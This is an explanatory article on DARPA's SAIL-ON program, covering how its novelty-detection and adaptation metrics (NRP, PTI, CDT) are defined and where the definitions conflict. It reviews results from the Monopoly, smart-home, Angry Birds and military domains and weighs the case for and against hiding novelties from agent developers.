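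On novelty 15, a hazard, Agent B had an NRP of only 0.12. Its asymptotic score against the baseline was 0.74, so it ended up with nearly three times the baseline's points on the same levels. On novelty 2, a bonus, Agent A had an NRP of 0.52 but an asymptotic score of 0.49. Its NRP made it look successful because the game had become easier, but it did no better than a baseline that made no attempt to adapt.

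Novelty 15 also shows why DARPA was right to want separate metrics for detection and performance. Agent A correctly detected the novelty in 84 percent of trials (see the detection table), but its performance score afterward was close to zero.

The military test separated detection from performance less clearly. Chadwick and colleagues gave an agent 1 point for destroying the target without friendly losses, 0.5 for leaving the target standing but losing nobody, and 0 for failure. They took a score of 1 to mean that the agent had detected the novelty and characterized it successfully, although a resilient agent could complete the mission without noticing anything unusual. They also planned to use the standard detection scores, which would reveal such a case.

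PTI removes the effect of difficulty that distorts NRP, but it depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline in the worked example scored 0.20 after the novelty instead of 0.40, the agent's overall PTI would rise from 0.60 to 0.75 with no change in its play. Against a baseline that scores zero, any positive score gives a perfect PTI of 1. Angry Birds had no clear best player, so Pinto and colleagues used the average of three competition agents as the baseline. An agent could therefore have a PTI above 0.5 and still score lower than the best of the three.

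*NovPhy* (2023), a later Angry Birds test, reports the share of levels an agent passes, both over all novel levels and over the last of them. Its formulas don't include a baseline, so a weak one can't inflate the scores, but a low pass rate may again reflect a hard novelty rather than a poor agent.

### One name, several formulas

The program's publications define the scores differently. The main differences are among the 2022 paper, the 2025 overview and DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics*, the documentation for the program's client software.

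| Definition | Pinto and colleagues (2022) | DARPA SAIL-ON (documentation) | Holder and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRP | Fraction: agent after ÷ (agent after + baseline before) | Ratio: agent after ÷ baseline before, over the final stretch | Ratio: agent after ÷ baseline before, over all novel instances or the first 10% |
| Asymptotic PTI | Fraction, under the name "asymptotic NRP" | Ratio: agent ÷ baseline | Fraction |
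| Final stretch | Adjustable; the last 10 of 100 novel levels in Angry Birds | Last 100 instances | Last 10% of novel instances |
| Does CDT exclude trials with an earlier false alarm? | Yes | Not in the formula | Yes |

These choices greatly change the scores. The adapting agent in the worked example has an overall NRP of 0.75 by the 2025 formula and 0.43 by the 2022 formula. By the documentation's formula, its NRP is 0.90 if the last 100 instances are also the last tenth. Its asymptotic PTI is either 0.64 or 1.80. Without the formula, a reader cannot tell whether a published NRP of 0.5 means that the agent matched the baseline's normal performance or reached only half of it.

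A paper's date doesn't reliably indicate how it calculates NRP either. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, which describes a Monopoly agent, already reported NRP as a ratio in 2021, using the evaluators' definition.

A ratio is easier to read than a fraction, but it has no upper limit, while a fraction always stays between 0 and 1. Both the 2022 paper and the documentation calculate NRP for each trial and then average the results, so with a ratio, one trial in which the baseline had bad luck can dominate the average. If the baseline won none of its nine normal Monopoly games, the ratio would be undefined.

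Under the documentation's looser CDT formula, the false-alarm trial in the four-trial example would count as correct if the agent kept its alarm on, and CDT would rise from 50 to 75 percent. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.evaluate.document_transcription* is stricter, counting a detection only if it comes at or after the novelty. It also calculates NRP over all novel instances and multiplies it by 100, whereas the documentation specifies the last 100 instances and no multiplication.

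The sources also differ on where they start counting detection delay. Pinto and colleagues count the instances an agent misses before it detects the novelty, so a perfect agent scores 0, while *NovPhy* includes the level on which the agent raises the alarm, so a perfect agent scores 1. The program's metrics code also starts at 1, but it returns the same score for an agent that never raises an alarm, so a failure to detect the novelty looks like instant detection unless the evaluator first removes those cases.

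## What the results show and whether the method is sound

SAIL-ON ran three major evaluations, each adding novelty types and domains. Holder and colleagues summarize the lessons but give no scores, so the evidence has to come from papers on individual domains. The studies in those papers differ in how well they separated agent builders from evaluators.

### Results from four domains

The Monopoly results come from the program's evaluators, although the agent's developers published them. Their agent, described in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, looks only one move ahead. It scores each position it could reach by adding four amounts: its unmortgaged property, the rent it expects to gain or lose over the next five turns, the same figure for five trips around the board, and the potential income from completing a color set. The formula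 uses values that a novelty might change, such as rents and the odds of each dice roll. The agent reads some of these from the board and estimates others from play.

In each trial the agent played 100 games against three baseline players. The table shows the percentage of trials in which it correctly detected the novelty and the percentage of games it won. Class novelties add new kinds of objects or actions, attribute novelties change values such as rents, and representation novelties rearrange the board or the color sets.

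| Novelty | Detected: agent | Detected: best competitor | Won: agent | Won: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Class, easy | 40.0 | 20.0 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| Class, medium | 46.7 | 20.0 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Class, hard | 48.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Attribute, hard | 75.0 | 20.0 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
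| Representation, easy | 52.0 | 3.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Representation, medium | 32.0 | 13.3 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
| Representation, hard | 32.0 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

The agent's success at detecting a novelty often did not match its success at coping with it. On hard class novelties, the agent detected the change twice as often as its best competitor but won far fewer games. On hard representation novelties, it detected the change in only 32 percent of trials, yet it won more often than in the normal game.

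That last result doesn't necessarily mean the agent adapted. Its three opponents could not adapt, and only one player can win. If rearranging the board hurt the opponents more than the agent, its win rate would rise even if it played exactly as before. The best competitor's 67.7 percent was also above the runner-up's normal 63.6 percent, which fits this explanation.

The table is less precise than its decimals suggest. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but several of the detection percentages are consistent with 25 to 31 trials per row. If so, 48 against 24 percent could mean as few as 12 trials against 6. The best competitor at detection and the best at winning may also be different teams. The field was small, too; Kejriwal and Thomas mention only three teams tested on their simulator around that time.

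The smart-home study offers better evidence of learning. It tested OTACON, a system that recognizes a resident's activities from sensor readings. The evaluators hid the novelties from OTACON's developers until the evaluation was over, though the two groups then wrote the paper together. OTACON measures how surprising each reading is under a statistical model of normal life in the home and checks for a lasting shift in that surprise. If it finds one and its accuracy has dropped, it retrains its classifier on data from after the shift.

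Holder, Eaves and colleagues ran 90 trials of 200 days for each of the eight novelty types. Five of them show the range of results:

| Novelty | CDT | Overall NRP | Initial PTI | Asymptotic PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors start working | 17% | 1.04 | 0.505 | 0.506 |
| One room's sensors stop working | 17% | 1.05 | 0.507 | 0.509 |
| Another resident's behavior is mixed in | 90% | 1.18 | 0.520 | 0.615 |
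| Visitors arrive | 91% | 0.92 | 0.576 | 0.608 |
| Cold makes motion sensors misfire | 57% | 1.16 | 0.499 | 0.540 |

OTACON usually missed the changes to the sensors, but its performance didn't suffer. The evaluators had expected the loss of a room's sensors to hurt performance immediately, so this is another case in which nobody could predict a novelty's difficulty. When another resident's behavior was mixed in, OTACON began barely ahead of the baseline and ended well ahead. The baseline never retrains, and an agent that was only resilient would have kept a constant lead, so the growing gap is good evidence that OTACON learned.

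The result is weaker evidence that an agent needs to detect novelty to learn. The evaluators gave OTACON the correct labels only after it raised an alarm, so the test's design made detection valuable. They also tested a system that received labels from the first day and retrained after every day, whether or not anything had changed. OTACON matched it on four of the eight novelty types, beat it on one and fell slightly short on three. Continuous retraining therefore worked about as well as detection followed by retraining, at least where labels were plentiful.

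*NovPhy* adds a comparison with people, using Angry Birds. Forty-seven volunteers, none of them experienced players, correctly detected the novelty in 96 percent of trials, usually on the first novel level. The best agent correctly detected it in about 45 percent. The study had no firewall, since the researchers who designed the novelties also trained the learning agents.

People also coped better than the agents with most novelties. When the slingshot moved to the other side of the screen, people passed 97 percent of their final levels and the agents passed none. With gravity inverted, people passed 92 percent and no agent passed more than 3 percent. The two best learning agents aimed with a trajectory planner that assumed the normal layout and normal gravity, so they could not have overcome these changes by practicing which targets to choose. These two agents beat people only when some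 objects became magnetic, with final pass rates of 75 and 72 percent, compared with 69 percent for people.

The agents and the human volunteers each had an advantage. The learning agents were told when the novelty began and had 40 novel levels to learn from, while the volunteers had four. But each volunteer went through ten trials, all of which contained a change, and could learn to expect one. Resetting the agents between trials prevented them from doing the same.

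For the military domain, Chadwick and colleagues describe a test but report no agent scores. Under their scoring table, an agent gets credit for detecting the novelty even if it aborts the mission, but never if it fails. An agent that turned back from every mission would score 0.5 each time and get full credit for detection, while one that recognized the missiles' longer range but was shot down would get no credit for detection.

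### What the program's leaders learned

Holder and colleagues conclude that an agent's performance after a novelty does not depend directly on how accurately it detects the novelty. The Monopoly and smart-home results support this, since agents in both domains did well under novelties they mostly failed to report. Good performance could come from adaptation, resilience or both. An agent therefore has to decide how to divide its effort between looking for changes and doing its task.

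The leaders' second, more surprising lesson concerns the methods for describing novelties that agent teams developed, as the final phase required. Holder and colleagues report that these methods did not significantly improve adaptation. They give no figures, so it is hard to tell whether accurate descriptions were useless or the agents' descriptions were too poor to help. The hint settings described earlier could have distinguished between these explanations, because they gave agents a correct description.

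Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, gives descriptions a bigger role in *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, a 2024 set of slides on lessons from SAIL-ON. He calls characterization necessary for separating harmless novelties from those that need a response. This doesn't quite contradict the program's leaders, because a description might help an agent decide whether to react without helping it react well. OTACON made that decision more simply, by checking whether its accuracy had fallen.

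Interactive and perceptual domains also turned out to differ fundamentally in how agents get feedback. A Monopoly player gets it by playing, but an image classifier may get no feedback on its errors unless someone supplies the correct labels. If an evaluator limits those labels, the test also measures how well the classifier uses the ones it gets. Comparing adaptation scores across the two kinds of domain is therefore risky, even though the formulas are the same.

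### The case for hidden novelties

The main argument for SAIL-ON's method is that designers can't prepare for changes they don't know about. Kejriwal and Thomas describe novelty hidden this way as free of "model-selection bias", which arises when developers try many versions of a system and keep whichever does best on the test. That version may just suit the test rather than have a general ability.

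Kejriwal and Thomas also call the experiments "double-blind", which is an overstatement. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug. In the Monopoly experiments, the developers did not know the novelties, but the evaluators ran the agents beforehand to check for crashes and could see how they played.

Scheirer explains that leaks do particular damage here because the range of possible novelties is unlimited, so even a vague clue can rule out most of what an agent would otherwise have to prepare for. One safeguard he proposes is to make the range of test novelties too large for anyone to program responses to most of them by hand. CartPole's vocabulary of 504 descriptions is probably too small to meet that standard, although each description covers changes of many sizes.

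The firewall made OTACON's developers prepare more broadly than the test required, as DARPA intended. They equipped the agent to handle activities it had never seen, but the evaluators had no real data on new activities and never tested for them. A team that knew the test would have had little reason to build that ability.

The research that the program's leaders cite is less helpful to their case. Holder and colleagues complain that the same people often design and evaluate an agent, and they cite *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, a 2018 study by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues. Researchers had spent years choosing image classifiers by their scores on the same CIFAR-10 test images. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points on new images that Recht and colleagues collected to resemble the old ones as closely as possible.

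This drop supports testing on fresh material, because scores on the familiar images overstated how well the classifiers would do on new ones. But if years of selection had caused the drop, the newest and highest-scoring classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, and they lost less than the others. Recht and colleagues concluded that repeated use of the old test probably didn't cause the drop and that the classifiers were sensitive to tiny differences between the two sets of images. The study also didn't test adaptation. It is therefore weak evidence of designer bias and no evidence that a firewall improves tests of novelty.

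A direct test would compare the same agents' scores on hidden novelties and on equally difficult novelties that their designers had chosen. Holder and colleagues report no such comparison, so the case for the firewall rests mostly on reasoning, which is strong.

### Objections to the method

Secrecy makes the results hard to check. Holder and colleagues concede that peer reviewers struggle to verify results when they can't see the novelties or how evaluators generated them, but they call the separation between evaluators and developers essential. The Monopoly agent's developers reported that it did badly on hard class novelties, but they couldn't investigate why because they didn't know what those novelties were.

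Much of this can be avoided, because the novelties only have to stay secret until the test is over. The smart-home researchers published their generator and the data needed to reproduce their trials. But evaluators then need new novelties for the next test. That matters more for large language models, which Holder and colleagues expect to play a growing role in this field. These models are trained on public text, so a published list of novelties could end up in their training data without any developer having read it.

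A second objection is that the agents' worlds were not very open. Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, distinguishes partially open worlds from fully open ones and argues that only fully open worlds can properly test intelligence. Partially open worlds may instead reward skills specific to the problem. Xu's abstract doesn't mention SAIL-ON, but the program's worlds seem only partially open. Agent teams knew the domain, the interface and the eight types of novelty, and a Monopoly agent only had to play modified versions of Monopoly.

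People involved in the program accept part of this criticism. Chadwick and colleagues say the hierarchy may not cover every possible novelty, and Scheirer asks whether it has any theoretical basis. Holder and colleagues write in their overview that true open-world tasks are those nobody has considered yet, even in simulation.

An evaluator can't score a change without knowing what it is and when it happened. Langley (2019) argues in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* that the real world offers few chances to introduce novelty on purpose, so realistic simulators are better for controlled experiments. Xu likewise accepts that partially open and even closed worlds can be useful if researchers examine the assumptions behind their systems. On this view, SAIL-ON's tests are legitimate experiments, but a good score in three games is only modest evidence of how an agent would fare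 in a real emergency.

The most serious limitation may be that each trial contained one sudden, permanent change. Real conditions can also shift gradually, change several times or return to normal. Holder, Eaves and colleagues exclude gradual drift and isolated anomalies from their definition of novelty, and they leave combinations of novelties to future work. DARPA had already acknowledged in its 2019 call that its draft hierarchy might be missing factors such as how often novelties occur and whether they are local or global.

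Using a single change lets evaluators tell what caused a drop in performance. But although the firewall hid the content of each novelty, agent teams knew there would be only one change per trial and could design for that. In its published algorithm, OTACON stops looking for changes once it has found one, and from then on it only retrains on newer data. This design is sensible for a SAIL-ON trial but poor for a home where visitors come and go.

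In its call, DARPA also planned to use mid-term evaluations to check whether its initial metrics were reasonable and perhaps to revise "overly ambitious" values. It had a fair reason, since nobody in 2019 knew what scores to expect on such tests, but the plan meant that DARPA could lower its targets after seeing the results. That would weaken a claim that the agents met the program's goals, but not a comparison between an agent and its baseline, because lowering a target leaves the scores unchanged.

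### What a fuller test would require

Langley, who later co-wrote the program overview, proposed a broader set of experiments before the results were available. An agent would go through several changes in one run, and researchers would plot its performance over time. The curve should drop at each change and rise as the agent recovers. Researchers would average over tens of runs and separately measure how long the agent took to detect each change and how fast it improved afterward. They would also vary how often changes occur, how many occur at once, and whether they affect all or only part of the environment.

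Langley expected global changes to hurt an agent's performance more than local ones but to allow faster recovery, because they give the agent more examples to learn from. One smart-home result fits that reasoning. When residents pretended to leave home more often each day, OTACON's accuracy fell further at first but recovered in fewer days. The researchers suggest that the extra false departures gave OTACON more to learn from.

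Langley also considered "which system wins?" the least informative question an experiment can answer, and thought it more useful to learn which part of an agent accounts for its success. He divided an agent into parts that perform the task, monitor for anomalies, diagnose their cause and repair the agent's knowledge. Researchers could switch off one part at a time and repeat the same trials. An agent that did equally well without monitoring and repair would be resilient rather than adaptive, a distinction that the program's scores alone often can't establish.

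*NovPhy* approaches the same problem by changing the tasks so that the old solution stops working and no other solution can bypass the novelty. A resilient agent is then much less likely to succeed by luck. However, detection becomes trivial, because an agent only has to notice that its usual method fails. *NovPhy* suggests testing detection in separate trials where the old solution still works.

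Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues propose a more demanding standard in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (2024). They distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning and argue that a fully developed system should be "antifragile". Like an immune system, it would recover from an adverse event and also get better at handling later ones. SAIL-ON could not measure this because it reset agents after every trial. To measure it, an evaluator would have to let an agent keep its memory through a series of different novelties, and vary their order between runs so that an easy novelty at the end would not be mistaken for improvement. The evaluator would then compare how well the agent recovered from each novelty with how well a copy recovered when it had met only that novelty.
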